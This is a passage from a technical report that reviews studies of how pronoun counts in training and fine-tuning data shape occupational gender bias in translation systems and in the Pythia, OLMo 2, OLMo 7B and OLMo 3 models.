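Iluz and colleagues also changed the training data, which is a more direct test than a correlation. They fine-tuned OpusMT (trained it further) on a small dataset with equal numbers of sentences like "He is the doctor" and "She is the doctor", along with their translations. They updated only the embeddings. In a second version, they first added every profession form to the vocabulary so that none would be split.

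| Language | Version | Accuracy | Male–female gap | Stereotype gap | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Original | 62.2% | 9.6 | 12.5 | 31.4 |
| German | Balanced sentences | 67.1% | −2.9 | 21.5 | 31.3 |
| German | Balanced sentences, no splitting | 67.8% | 1.1 | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Spanish | Original | 56.3% | 16.4 | 16.7 | 42.8 |
| Spanish | Balanced sentences | 58.9% | 10.9 | 20.0 | 42.0 |
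| Spanish | Balanced sentences, no splitting | 58.0% | 14.0 | 18.2 | 38.3 |
| Hebrew | Original | 52.1% | 12.3 | 40.4 | 36.0 |
| Hebrew | Balanced sentences | 54.0% | 7.8 | 35.1 | 35.8 |
| Hebrew | Balanced sentences, no splitting | 52.4% | 10.4 | 40.7 | 35.1 |

The male–female gap is the F1 score for men minus the F1 score for women. The stereotype gap also uses F1 scores. BLEU measures how closely translations match human translations.

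The balanced sentences narrowed the male–female gap in all three languages, and in German they slightly reversed it. But the stereotype gap grew by 9 points in German and 3.3 in Spanish. It shrank by 5.3 points in Hebrew, where it remained very large.

The two gaps can move in opposite directions because a translator can start using feminine forms more often without using them in the right places. These invented figures show how:

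| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Men in mostly male jobs | 90% | 90% |
| Men in mostly female jobs | 70% | 60% |
| Women in mostly male jobs | 50% | 55% |
| Women in mostly female jobs | 70% | 95% |
| Male–female gap | 20 points | 0 points |
| Stereotype gap | 20 points | 35 points |

Most of the improvement for women is in jobs where the translator already came close to using the feminine form. Fine-tuning the embeddings could have made all feminine forms a little more likely. That would change the translation for many nurses but few mechanics, and it would also produce more errors for male nurses. Fine-tuning did not change the model's other layers, which connect the pronoun to the profession.

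*Does Context Help Mitigate Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation?* (2024) found a similar pattern with a different remedy. It compares systems that translate single sentences with systems that also use the surrounding text. In translations into German and French, the extra context led to many more feminine forms. But for women, the difference in accuracy between stereotypically female and stereotypically male professions also grew.

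Balancing the counts in a small fine-tuning dataset is therefore not enough to remove a stereotype. This fits the suspicion that physicians and nurses might have had different rates of neutral pronouns even with equal numbers of edits.

The experiment doesn't show what would happen if the counts were balanced from the start, because OpusMT had already been trained on a corpus with far more masculine forms when the few simple sentences were added. Each of those sentences also mentioned only one person, so they didn't train the model to identify which of two people a pronoun refers to.

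Preventing splitting brought little further benefit. Compared with balanced sentences alone, it brought the male–female gap closer to zero in German but widened it in Spanish and Hebrew. The stereotype gap shrank by 1.8 points in Spanish, hardly changed in German and grew in Hebrew. BLEU fell in all three languages, by as much as 3.7 points. This is a weak test of splitting, though, because the models had only three passes through the small dataset to learn the new whole-word tokens, whereas they had already learned the old pieces during their original training.

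### Newer systems and training counts

Several newer studies test large language models as translators without counting the forms in their training data. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026), for example, finds that every system tested, including GPT 5, favours masculine forms when it translates occupations from Basque into Spanish and French. It compares the translations with labour statistics on who does each job, not with how often each form appears in the training data. Ivanovs, Welsh and Selenica (2026), who also didn't count the forms, tested the older OPUS-MT in *Mitigating Gender Bias in English-Ukrainian Machine Translation Models* and found that it used the right gender for 52% of women in stereotypically female jobs but only 10% of those in stereotypically male ones.

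The closest recent work that counts masculine and feminine forms is on speech translation. Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, studied sentences such as "I have become a student", where the Italian for "become" is "diventata" for a female speaker and "diventato" for a male one. Many of the test words are not job titles. The models were trained on a single public dataset, so the researchers could count both forms of every word.

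When Conti and colleagues' main model produced a feminine form, that form was usually rarer than the masculine one in the training data (88% of cases in Spanish, 86% in French and 92% in Italian). They conclude that the models learned a general preference for masculine forms instead of copying the counts for each word. They argue that this challenges the assumption that gender bias simply reflects the training data, and cite Iluz and colleagues as an example of researchers who make that assumption.

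Those percentages are weaker evidence against an effect of word counts than they seem. The model received the speaker's voice as input, and it produced the correct form for 77% to 81% of the feminine terms. Since most feminine forms were rarer than their masculine counterparts, a model that used the voice to choose the form would often produce the rarer one, even if word counts strongly influenced its choice when the voice was unclear.

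Another experiment removed the information from the audio, so the model had to rely on what it had learned about the target language. Its average preference for masculine forms was then 74% to 81%, compared with a masculine share of 68% to 71% in the training data. For "diventato", the masculine share was 57% but the preference was 85%. With the audio restored, the model gave "diventata" a 99% preference in the same example.

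The test without audio is closer to having MOBERT predict an unnamed nurse's pronoun. Its result makes it more plausible that some of what MOBERT learned was shared across occupations.

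## Swapping pronouns during pretraining: Pythia and OLMo 2

Most of the translation results are correlations between word counts and errors, so they can't show that the counts caused the errors. A more direct method is to change the pronouns in a model's training text, train the model again and compare the two versions. Schaefer and Roberts did this with MOBERT, but they made their edits after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. Two other groups have edited the pretraining text.

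Both groups repeated only part of pretraining because a full run takes a lot of compute. Biderman and colleagues used 33,500 GPU-hours to train the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, so repeating the last 7% would take about 2,300.

### The Pythia swap

In 2023, Biderman and colleagues published an experiment on four Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They took a saved version of each model with 21 billion of its 300 billion training tokens (7%) left, replaced the masculine pronouns in the remaining text with feminine ones, and finished training. The documents and their order stayed the same, so any systematic difference between the original and retrained models should come from the pronouns. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also tried swapping the pronouns in the last 63 billion tokens (21%).

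The swap changed "he" to "she" and left "she" as it was, so the pronouns near every occupation were almost all feminine. Counterfactual data augmentation, by contrast, can give every occupation equal numbers of "he" and "she". The swap didn't change names or nouns, so a document about a mechanic called John would refer to him as "she". EleutherAI, the research group that led the project, advises against using the retrained models for anything except studying the influence of pronouns.

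This edit was far larger than the one used for MOBERT. If masculine pronouns made up just 0.1% of the 21 billion tokens, the swap changed 21 million tokens. MOBERT's 64 edits for nurses may have been too few, but the swap here probably made enough edits for common occupations.

The models had also already trained on nearly all of this text. Biderman and colleagues used the versions of Pythia trained for 300 billion tokens on a 207-billion-token collection without near-duplicates, which meant about one and a half passes through the collection. Both the short and the long swap fell within the second pass. A document that had "he" for a manager in the first pass had "she" in the second, so training on the edited pronouns had to counteract earlier training on the originals in the same sentences.

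### Turning WinoBias into a question

The original WinoBias experiments used software built for pronoun resolution. The Pythia models only continue a text, so Biderman and colleagues turned each item into a question. One item gives the sentence "The mover greeted the librarian and asked the librarian where the books were," followed by a question about whether "him" or "her" could replace "the librarian". The pronoun to which the model gives the higher probability counts as its answer. Here "her" is the stereotypical answer.

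They used only the half of WinoBias in which the original pronoun matches the stereotype, and counted how often the model chose that pronoun. A model that always follows the stereotype would score 100%, and one that guesses would score about 50%. This score differs from the stereotype gap, which would be zero for a model that guesses.

The new format also changes the task from pronoun resolution to pronoun prediction, because the sentence about the librarian no longer contains a pronoun. (Biderman and colleagues describe the sentences as containing a pronoun, but the example they print has none.) The results are therefore more comparable to MOBERT's than to other WinoBias scores, although "they" wasn't one of the options.

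### Fewer stereotyped answers at every size

The swap lowered the share of stereotyped answers in all four models. In the largest model, the share fell from above 50% to below 50% during retraining, so the model ended up favoring answers that go against the stereotype.

A second test, CrowS-Pairs, compares the probability of a stereotyped sentence with that of a less stereotyped version. The swap reduced the preference for stereotyped sentences at every model size, most clearly in the larger models. But the scores were noisy during training, and Biderman and colleagues leave open whether the noise came from the models or from the test. The retrained models were only slightly worse than the originals at predicting words in ordinary passages, so general damage to the models is unlikely to explain the lower bias.

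The experiment is good evidence that pronouns in the training text affect which pronouns a model connects with jobs, but weaker evidence that the models learned anything about particular jobs. Feminine pronouns became more common throughout the edited text, and "her" replaced both "him" and "his". A model could respond by making "her" more likely after any noun, and that alone would lower the score.

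The invented figures below show how, assuming a test with equal numbers of mostly male and mostly female occupations and a swap that multiplies the odds of "her" by the same factor for every occupation.

| | Before the swap | Odds of "her" × 6 | Odds of "her" × 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Him" for mostly male occupations | 80% | 40% | 7% |
| "Her" for mostly female occupations | 50% | 86% | 98% |
| Stereotyped answers overall | 65% | 63% | 53% |

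In the last column, the model predicts "her" almost every time, and its score looks almost unbiased. It still prefers "her" more strongly for librarians than for movers, so the association between gender and each occupation is exactly as strong as before. Separate scores for mostly male and mostly female occupations would have shown this, but Biderman and colleagues report only a combined score.

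### Why might the largest model have reversed?

An equal push towards "her" across occupations can lower the score to about 50%, but shouldn't lower it further. To score below 50% on a balanced test, a model has to choose "her" more often for the mostly male occupations than for the mostly female ones. Something besides an equal push must therefore have affected the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

Biderman and colleagues suggest that larger models can learn more complex relationships between occupations and pronouns, which would make them both less stereotyped on WinoBias and more responsive to the swap. But they also suggest that greater capacity explains why the larger models were more biased on CrowS-Pairs before the swap. Capacity isn't a very informative explanation if it fits both more bias and less bias.

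Word frequency could also produce a reversal. The toy model used earlier for MOBERT can show this, with "her" in place of the neutral pronouns and a prior association equivalent to 50 examples. If a mostly male occupation starts with a 20% probability of "her" and then appears with 200 feminine pronouns in the edited text, that probability rises to 84%. A mostly female occupation that starts at 50% but appears with only 40 feminine pronouns rises to 72%. The mostly male occupation ends up higher because the edited text contains more examples of it.

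If the mostly male occupations in WinoBias appear with pronouns more often than the mostly female ones, the reversal would be a frequency effect of the kind Schaefer and Roberts propose. Nobody has shown that they do, at least in the part of the text that Biderman and colleagues edited.

A simpler possibility is that the reversal at one model size happened by chance. Once a model answers "her" to almost everything, a few answers can decide whether its score is above or below 50%. Biderman and colleagues report no repeated runs, and van der Wal and colleagues found that gender-bias scores can vary a good deal from run to run. The fall in the score is much more reliable than the reversal because it appeared at all four sizes.

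### Late text counts for more than its share

The size of the effect is informative because the swap covered so little of the training. If an occupation has 90% masculine pronouns throughout the original text, changing them all to feminine in the last 7% lowers the masculine share over all of training to 84%, and the longer swap lowers it to 71%. A model that weighted all of its training text equally would still give "him" a much higher probability than "her".

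So if the largest model did come to prefer "her" for many mostly male occupations, it must have given the most recent text extra weight, even though each late example should have had a fairly small effect. Pythia's learning rate falls along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. It was only about 11% of the peak when the short swap began, and about 19% when the long one did.

MOBERT was also trained on its edited sentences last, after BERT-Base had been trained on a great deal of general text. Comparing the 64 edits with all the earlier examples of nurses would therefore understate the edits' possible effect. But the same is true of any unedited "she" for nurses in the medical abstracts, which were part of the same final stage of training.

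### Targeted edits in OLMo 2

Nadkarni and colleagues made a more selective change in 2025, using the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, a family of models from the research institute Ai2. The models' training text, its order and many saved versions of the models are public. Hardly any experiment of this kind is possible without these materials. Ai2 likewise points out that researchers studying frequency can't count words in training data they can't see.

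Nadkarni and colleagues first picked a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and selected the WinoBias items on which it showed a gender bias, separating those where the bias favoured men from those where it favoured women. They then searched the text used to train the model just before that checkpoint for documents mentioning the professions in those items. Finally, they swapped the gender of the pronouns in the matching documents, returned to the previous checkpoint and trained the model on the edited text. They did this three times for each condition.

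| Bias to reduce | Model | Training steps repeated | Target items | Documents changed | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards men | 1B | 5,500–6,000 | 82 | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| Towards men | 7B | 2,000–2,150 | 29 | 7.7% | 0.4% |
| Towards women | 1B | 5,500–6,000 | 91 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Towards women | 7B | 2,000–2,150 | 18 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

The edits reduced the bias on these items but didn't remove it. Nadkarni and colleagues show the results in a bar chart without printed values, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its exact size.

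A partial effect is roughly what one should expect, because all the earlier text kept its original pronouns. The edited portion made up 8% of the 1B model's training up to the test and 7% of the 7B model's, about the same as in the short Pythia swap. For an occupation with a 90% masculine share, changing every masculine pronoun in the edited portion would lower the overall share to 83% or 84%.

The OLMo 2 experiment has two advantages over the Pythia one. It worked in both directions, so the result doesn't depend on training a model on many more instances of "she". Nadkarni and colleagues also used WinoBias for its original purpose, pronoun resolution. When the sentence already contains "she", making feminine pronouns more likely in general wouldn't obviously lead a model to link that pronoun to one occupation rather than the other. The change in bias is therefore more likely to reflect what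 the model learned about the professions.

The matching was still crude. A document can mention a nurse once and then use "he" for a dozen other people, and the swap would change all of those pronouns. It would also miss documents that support the association without naming the profession. The results also call for caution because editing 12.1% of the documents changes much of the 1B model's training text about men and women in general, including many people unconnected to the target professions.

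The small number of items limits what the 7B results can show. With 18 items, a single changed answer moves the result by 5.6 percentage points. Three training runs help average out the randomness of training, but they add no new sentences, and several items may involve the same profession. The 1B results, with 82 and 91 items, deserve more weight.

### Why retrain on the original text?

Choosing items because a model answered them in a biased way leads to regression to the mean. Some of those answers reflect a stable association, but others were near ties that happened to come out biased at that checkpoint. If the researchers trained the model again without any edits, some of the near ties would come out the other way and the bias would seem to shrink. Looking for a checkpoint with as many suitable items as possible, as Nadkarni and colleagues recommend, makes this effect stronger.

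They guard against regression to the mean by also retraining on the original text several times and comparing the edited runs with these unedited ones, rather than with the checkpoint they used to choose the items. Both sets of runs should regress by the same amount, so the difference between them is a fair estimate of the effect of the edits.

For their experiments with exam questions, they selected questions that the model had answered correctly at a given checkpoint, so its accuracy on them was 100% by definition. When they repeated the same stretch of training on the same text in the same order, average accuracy fell to between 78.0% and 89.8%, depending on the model and the set of questions. Nadkarni and colleagues attribute this drop to unavoidable noise from spreading the computation over many GPUs. Without the retrained baseline, they would have attributed an extra 10 to 22 percentage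 points of lost accuracy to their edits.

The same thing happened in the other direction. On questions the model had not yet learned, accuracy rose from zero to between 11.9% and 21.3% without any change to the text.

The baseline solves the problem for the selected items, but those items may still not be typical of WinoBias. An edit may have a larger effect when a model is already close to changing its answer, so selecting strongly or weakly biased items could make the average effect different from what it would be on all of WinoBias.

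Biderman and colleagues didn't face this problem in the same form, because they used every stereotypical item rather than picking those on which their models were biased.

### The parallel experiment on facts

Nadkarni and colleagues ran a similar experiment on facts, which gives a better idea of why changing co-occurrences has only a partial effect. They tested whether the models could complete sentences such as "The capital city of France is" by choosing the right answer from a list. They selected facts that a model had just learned, meaning it first answered correctly at one checkpoint and kept doing so at every later checkpoint they tested.

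They then replaced every document in the preceding portion of text that mentioned both halves of the fact, such as "France" and "Paris", with an unrelated document. This affected 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents. Across five training runs for each condition, average accuracy was clearly lower than in the runs on the original text, but still 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always picks the most common answer for that type of question.

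If the recent co-occurrences had been the only source of the new facts, accuracy should have dropped to that baseline. It didn't, so the models must have learned something from other documents. They could have used pairs from earlier in training, or combined one document that connects Paris to the Eiffel Tower with another that connects the tower to France.

Accuracy fell to the baseline when Nadkarni and colleagues made a harsher edit, replacing every document that mentioned either half of the fact. This affected between 17.3% and 43.7% of the documents, which could have damaged the models in general. But accuracy on other facts hardly changed, so the drop does seem to have come from losing the documents about those particular people, places and products.

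Adding co-occurrences had the opposite effect. When Nadkarni and colleagues moved documents containing both halves of a fact into an earlier portion of the text, the models learned more of the facts sooner, but not all of them, even though they had learned every one by the next checkpoint in the original run.

Nadkarni and colleagues also tried replacement documents that expressed the same type of relation about other things, instead of unrelated ones, which bears on whether a model learns about a specific word or a general pattern. For the France example, these could be documents about other countries and their capitals. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the extra examples of the pattern didn't make up for the missing pair. For pronouns, this would suggest that examples about physicians can't fully replace examples about nurses. The comparison is limited, though, because "their" works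 for any worker, while no general rule gives the capital of France.

Poor matching may also explain some of the remaining accuracy. Nadkarni and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge samples of the documents selected by several methods, including simple co-occurrence and keyword search. Depending on the method and the questions, only 9.8% to 61.3% of the sampled documents contained enough information to answer the question they had been matched to. People and GPT-5 agreed only moderately. Still, searching for two words in the same document evidently returns many irrelevant documents, and it probably misses some relevant ones. A search for professions and pronouns is likely to have the same weakness.

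The case for a causal role is therefore stronger than the partial effects might suggest. Changing the pronouns near a profession changes the bias, and changing the pairs in factual text changes a model's factual knowledge. But neither result shows that counts of nearby words are the whole cause, and some evidence suggests they aren't. *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (2024) tests 28 models on sentences without words strongly associated with either gender. The models behaved fairly in only 9% to 41% of those sentences.

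That finding doesn't rule out word counts in the training data as the source. A model trained on text with far more uses of "he" than "she" could prefer "he" regardless of the other words in a sentence. The training task also matters, since Weller and colleagues got different pronoun choices from encoders and decoders trained on the same text.

### Did common occupations change more?

Neither experiment tests whether word frequency explains the gap between physicians and nurses. Both changed gender share, the proportion of pronouns that are masculine or feminine. Testing frequency would require comparing occupations that are common in the edited text with rare ones, but neither Biderman and colleagues nor Nadkarni and colleagues report results for individual occupations.

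Like the MOBERT edits, the Pythia swap confounds the number of edits with the gender share. It changed only masculine pronouns, so nurses would have had few edits partly because their pronouns were already mostly feminine. Simply comparing edit counts with changes in bias would therefore not separate the two effects.

The information needed for a better comparison is public, however. EleutherAI has released the retrained models, including the one that reversed direction (EleutherAI's *pythia intervention 6.9b deduped*) and the one from the longer swap (EleutherAI's *pythia-intervention-long-1.4b-deduped* (2023)). The accompanying descriptions don't include results by profession. The project's documentation, which Ecosyste.ms has copied, explains how to download the training data and view the text used at any training step. Its list of published benchmark results doesn't include WinoBias.

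A researcher could therefore produce the missing breakdown without training anything:

1. Count how often each of the 40 WinoBias occupations appears in the last 21 billion tokens, and how many masculine and feminine pronouns appear near it.
2. Give the original and retrained models the same questions and record the probabilities of "him" and "her", rather than only the preferred answer.
3. Calculate how much the log-odds of "her" rose for each occupation.
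4. Compare common and rare occupations that had a similar gender share before the swap.

Log-odds matter here because the probability of "her" has less room to rise for a librarian than for a mover. If the log-odds rose by about the same amount for every occupation, the models mostly learned to prefer "her" in general, and the number of edits for a particular occupation mattered little. If they rose more for common occupations than for rare ones with the same original gender share, the frequency explanation would have much better support than MOBERT's five rates provide.

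Each model size appears to have only one retrained version, so a pattern in a single model could be chance. But all four sizes were trained on the same edited text, and a difference between common and rare occupations that appeared in all four would be hard to dismiss. The comparison would still be about "her" rather than "they", and a model already trained on many examples of "she" and "her" for individual workers might learn the switch to "her" from fewer examples than it needs to start using "they" for a single nurse.

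## From training data to chat models: OLMo across 220 occupations and OLMo 3

The pronoun swaps in Pythia and OLMo 2 changed base models, which only continue a text. Most people use chat models, which developers make from base models through post-training. This usually includes further training on example conversations and on judgements of which answers are better. The pronouns in a chat model's answers could depend on word counts in the pretraining text, word counts in the post-training data, or something that word counts don't measure. Ai2 has released the data from both stages for its OLMo models, so researchers can compare it with what the models write.

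### Gender shares for 220 occupations

*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024; presented at the language resources conference LREC in May 2026) compares the gender shares of 220 occupations in Dolma, a public collection of three trillion tokens, with their gender shares in the output of OLMo 7B, which Ai2 trained on Dolma. The 220 occupations include nurse, physician, surgeon and doctor, four of the five in the MOBERT test.

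For each occupation, the researchers retrieved 100,000 documents that contained the job title. They then looked for sentences that contained both the title and one of 15 female words (such as "she" and "wife") or 15 male words. Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male words. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8%.

These shares are rough, because the method doesn't check whom a gendered word refers to or whether the title refers to a person. The list includes ambiguous words such as "model", "judge" and "conductor". For example, a sentence about the car model that a man bought for his son would count towards the male share of fashion models.

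To measure the gender share in the model's output, Thaler and colleagues used 23 openings for each of the 220 occupations, such as "On a typical day, the nurse", and had OLMo 7B continue each one 50 times at each of four randomness settings. This produced about a million responses per model. They labelled a response male or female if all its gendered words were of one gender and discarded the rest.

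The output had a lower female share than Dolma in all 22 occupational sectors except cleaning. The biggest drops were in farming, fishing and forestry (15.7 percentage points) and in installation and repair (14.1 points). But occupations with a higher female share in Dolma tended to have a higher share in the output, and Thaler and colleagues describe this correlation as strong for every prompt and setting.

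They conclude that the model amplifies the imbalance in its training data. But some of the difference could come from how they measured it, since they seem to have counted individual words in Dolma but whole responses in the output. Suppose 100 texts each use one gendered word for a worker, 80 for men and 20 for women, and a quarter of the texts in each group also use one for a spouse of the other gender. The texts contain 85 male words and 40 female ones, a female share of 32%. If we discard the mixed texts and count the rest, 60 male and 15 female texts remain, so the female share drops 12 points to 20% solely because we changed how we counted.

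The correlation is harder to dismiss, and it fits the account of training in which predictions move towards each pronoun's share of the text. It doesn't prove that Dolma was the cause, because occupations that are mostly male in Dolma are probably mostly male in other large collections of English too. The pronoun swaps are better evidence on that question.

### What equal samples leave out

Retrieving the same number of documents for every occupation is a sensible way to measure gender share, but it removes corpus frequency from the comparison. If "lawyer" occurred in 50 million Dolma documents and "zoologist" in 200,000, each would still contribute 100,000. The results can't show whether OLMo 7B treats common and rare occupations differently.

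It wouldn't take much to put frequency back. Thaler and colleagues found their documents with a search index, and an index of that kind can also report how many documents match each title. With those totals, a researcher could fit this equation to the 220 occupations:

log-odds of a female response = b₀ + b₁D + b₂F + b₃(D × F)

D is the log-odds of a female word in Dolma, and F is the mean-centered logarithm of the number of matching documents. The coefficient b₁ shows how closely the output follows the training share for an occupation of average frequency, and b₃ shows whether that changes with frequency.

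A positive b₃ would mean that the model follows the training share more closely for common occupations, while its predictions for rare ones are closer to some general default. A negative b₃ would mean that the model exaggerates the share for rare occupations, as Rudinger and colleagues feared. A precise estimate close to zero would mean that frequency matters little here once gender share is known.

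The equal samples would help with this analysis. With only a few mentions of each rare title, the estimates of D for those titles would be noisy, which would make the relationship look weaker. A researcher could easily mistake that for a positive b₃. With 100,000 documents per title, the noise should be small except for titles that seldom appear with a gendered word.

A result near zero wouldn't settle the question for MOBERT, though. A title found in 100,000 documents is rare only for a web-scale collection, and 100,000 is about 1,500 times the 64 edits for nurses. Once a model has been trained on that much text, its prediction may be close to the training share whether the title is common or rare.

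### After tuning, more women in nearly every sector

Thaler and colleagues also tested two chat versions of OLMo 7B. Ai2 made the first, OLMo 7B SFT, by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model further on example prompts with good responses. Ai2 then trained the SFT version on pairs of responses, one marked as better than the other, to make the second, OLMo 7B Instruct.

The table shows how the female share of each model's responses differed from the share in Dolma, in percentage points.

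| Sector | Base model | SFT | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare practitioners | −12.6 | +19.1 | +37.0 |
| Life and social science | −5.4 | +31.6 | +51.8 |
| Architecture and engineering | −7.1 | +20.7 | +50.9 |
| Cleaning | +2.7 | +11.2 | +29.3 |
| Construction and extraction | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |
| Installation and repair | −14.1 | −3.4 | +7.1 |

The SFT model had a higher female share than Dolma in 21 of the 22 sectors, and the Instruct model did in all 22. The correlation with Dolma weakened, and Thaler and colleagues describe it as moderate to low.

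The base model and the chat models had different prompts, so comparing them isn't entirely fair. The base model continued a sentence, while the chat models answered requests such as "Describe a specific person who is a nurse." Asking for a profile of a person may have caused some of the increase. However, the two chat models had the same prompts, and the female share was 5 to 30 points higher for Instruct than for SFT in every sector. The training on pairs of responses must have caused at least that part of the increase.

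The female share didn't rise equally in every sector. The sector scores imply that it was about 19% for architecture and engineering and 13% for construction in Dolma, the pretraining text. In the Instruct model's responses, the shares were roughly 70% and 23%, so the gap between the two sectors grew from 6 points to about 47. Measured as odds, the female share rose about tenfold in engineering but only twofold in construction.

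The gender share in the pretraining text can't explain that difference, but a frequency effect in the tuning data might. If the example conversations mention engineers much more often than bricklayers, the model would have had more chances to learn a new default for engineers, much as MOBERT had more edited examples for physicians. Alternatively, whoever wrote or rated the responses may have deliberately included women in professional jobs but not in manual ones. Counting the job titles in the tuning data, and the gender of the people who hold them, would help to separate the two explanations.

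The sector scores don't separate nurses from physicians. Both are in the group of 20 healthcare practitioner jobs, whose female share was about 41% in Dolma, around 30% in the base model's output and around 80% in the Instruct model's. A sector can also look balanced when its jobs are not. The Instruct model scored 0.00, meaning perfect balance, for protective service, a group of nine jobs that includes sheriff and lifeguard. All nine are very unlikely to have been exactly balanced, so the researchers probably pooled them before computing the score.

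### OLMo 3 at four stages of training

A newer experiment does report on individual occupations. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak tested the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 as a base model and after each of three stages of post-training:

- supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 2.1 million prompts with responses
- direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse responses
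- reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts tasks whose answers a program can check

Each version wrote short narratives about a person with one of 15 occupations, who either had or hadn't been to university. The prompt left out the person's gender and asked the model to fill in missing details such as name, gender and ethnicity. Each version wrote 20 narratives for every combination of occupation and education at each of four levels of randomness, making 2,400 per version and 9,600 in total.

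A second language model then labelled the gender of each narrative's main character as male, female or not stated. Counting pronouns wouldn't have worked well, because many narratives were in the first person. Gadhia and colleagues checked the labels on another 9,600 narratives, for which they had told OLMo 3 the character's gender, and found that 90.5% were right.

Post-training made female characters more likely. Compared with the base model, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after SFT, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times after RLVR. Most of the increase happened during SFT. The later increases are small, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap a great deal (1.72 to 3.11 after SFT, 2.14 to 4.62 after RLVR), so the evidence that the three versions differ from each other is much weaker than the evidence that they all differ from the base model.

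Occupation affected the odds of a female character far more than training stage did. Gadhia and colleagues compared every occupation with "artist" and found odds ratios of 7.40 for nurses, 1.10 for doctors, 0.23 for engineers and 0.006 for carpenters. The odds of a female character were 6.7 times as high for a nurse as for a doctor, a bigger difference than all of post-training made.

To turn these odds ratios into percentages, we need a starting percentage. For the table, we invented a figure of 60% female artists for the base model and applied the reported ratios to it.

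| Occupation | Base model | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 92% | 97% |
| Doctor | 62% | 84% |
| Artist | 60% | 82% |
| Engineer | 26% | 52% |
| Carpenter | 1% | 3% |

The order of the occupations stays the same. The gap between nurses and doctors shrinks from 29 points to 13, but only because the figure for nurses is already near its maximum. An equal shift towards "her" had the same effect in the invented figures for Pythia.

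The table can't show whether post-training affected some occupations more than others, because the regression behind it assumes that the effect was the same for all of them. It estimates one effect for each stage and one for each occupation, with no interactions between the two. The figure of 7.40 for nurses is therefore an average over all four versions of the model. The sector results for OLMo 7B suggest that the assumption could be quite wrong. Gadhia and colleagues find that male-dominated occupations remain the least likely to get female characters after post-training, but a regression with separate stage effects for each occupation would be more informative.

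Half the prompts about doctors describe someone who did not go to university, which is unrealistic. University education doubled the odds of a female character across all occupations (an odds ratio of 2.03), so the figures for doctors might be different if the prompts used only realistic profiles.

### The base model already leaned female

In nearly all of the 84 occupations that Gadhia and colleagues considered for their test, women made up a larger share of the characters written by OLMo 3's base model than of US workers. In some mostly male occupations, most of the model's characters were women. Before post-training, the older OLMo 7B underrepresented women, with female shares even lower than those in Dolma, its training data.

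The prompts may account for much of this. OLMo 7B continued phrases such as "The nurse went to", which could begin many kinds of text. The prompt for OLMo 3 asked for an engaging, realistic narrative about someone's background, aspirations and challenges, and women may be more common in that genre. The pretraining text also changed, and newer collections are likely to contain more text by chat models, which often write about women. Running both base models on both sets of prompts would show how much each change contributed.

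Post-training can't be the only source of the female lean in OLMo 3, though researchers who see only the finished chat model could easily attribute all of it to post-training.

### Can word counts in the fine-tuning data explain the shift?

Gadhia and colleagues looked in the SFT data for an explanation of the increase in female characters. They counted 2,412,130 female words, 7.7% more than the 2,239,724 male words, but mentions of the 15 occupations were mostly male. They conclude that neither finding explains the increase.

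That conclusion is probably too strong, because a small surplus in the data can accompany a large shift in the model's predictions. The surplus compares the data with an even split, but the effect of training depends on what the model predicted beforehand. In the Wikipedia counts that Valentini and colleagues used, male words were about three times as common as female ones. A model that moved from that ratio to the ratio in the SFT data would increase its odds of a female word by a factor of 3.2, which is more than the 2.31 that Gadhia and colleagues observed after SFT.

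This argument is weaker for OLMo 3 than it would be for a model that started with mostly male characters. OLMo 3's base model already wrote mainly about women in some of these occupations, and nearly balanced text should lower the share of women there rather than raise it. The overall count also mixes stories about workers with everything else in the data, so it is weak evidence of which gender the model would learn to give story characters by default.

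The count by occupation has a different problem. Gadhia and colleagues classified each worker's gender using the user's side of the conversations, but fine-tuning usually trains a model to predict only the assistant's side. If Ai2 followed that practice, the mostly male mentions come from text that OLMo 3 processed during SFT but didn't learn to produce. For example, the audit would count a user's request for help with an email to "my doctor" about "his" advice, but miss dozens of stories in the responses about a doctor called Sarah.

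The next place to look is the assistant's responses in the fine-tuning data. Developers often use existing chat models to write these responses, and a new model would learn any preference for female characters in them. Classifying the workers in the responses would need the same tools and data as the original audit.

### Why counts mean less after supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning works much like pretraining, so counts of "she" matter in the same way. DPO works differently. In simplified form, its loss for a pair of responses is:

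loss = −log σ(β × (gain for the better response − gain for the worse response))

The gain is the logarithm of how many times more probable a response has become since DPO began. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The loss falls when the better response becomes more probable relative to the worse one.

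The difference between the counts of "she" in the better and worse responses is therefore a better predictor of what the model learns in DPO than the count in the better responses alone. If 1,000 better responses about nurses use "she" and so do the 1,000 worse ones they are paired with, the pronoun doesn't help the model tell them apart. If only 600 of the worse responses use it, "she" becomes a sign of a better response, even if the raters never thought about gender.

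In RLVR, the model writes its own answers and a program rewards the correct ones, so there are no responses to count in advance. A character's gender seldom affects the reward, so any change in gender at this stage is presumably a side effect of other changes in how the model writes. That may be why the odds ratio hardly changed from DPO to RLVR.

An edit count fits MOBERT well because the model had only one kind of training. For a chat model, a researcher would need separate figures for pretraining and SFT, a difference for DPO, and probably no figure for RLVR.

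### Rare occupations were left out

The OLMo 3 experiment can't show how post-training affects rare occupations, because Gadhia and colleagues excluded job titles with fewer than 500 mentions in the SFT data. They started with 284 titles from earlier research on bias. Applying this cutoff and removing entries that weren't ordinary jobs left 84, from which they picked the final 15.

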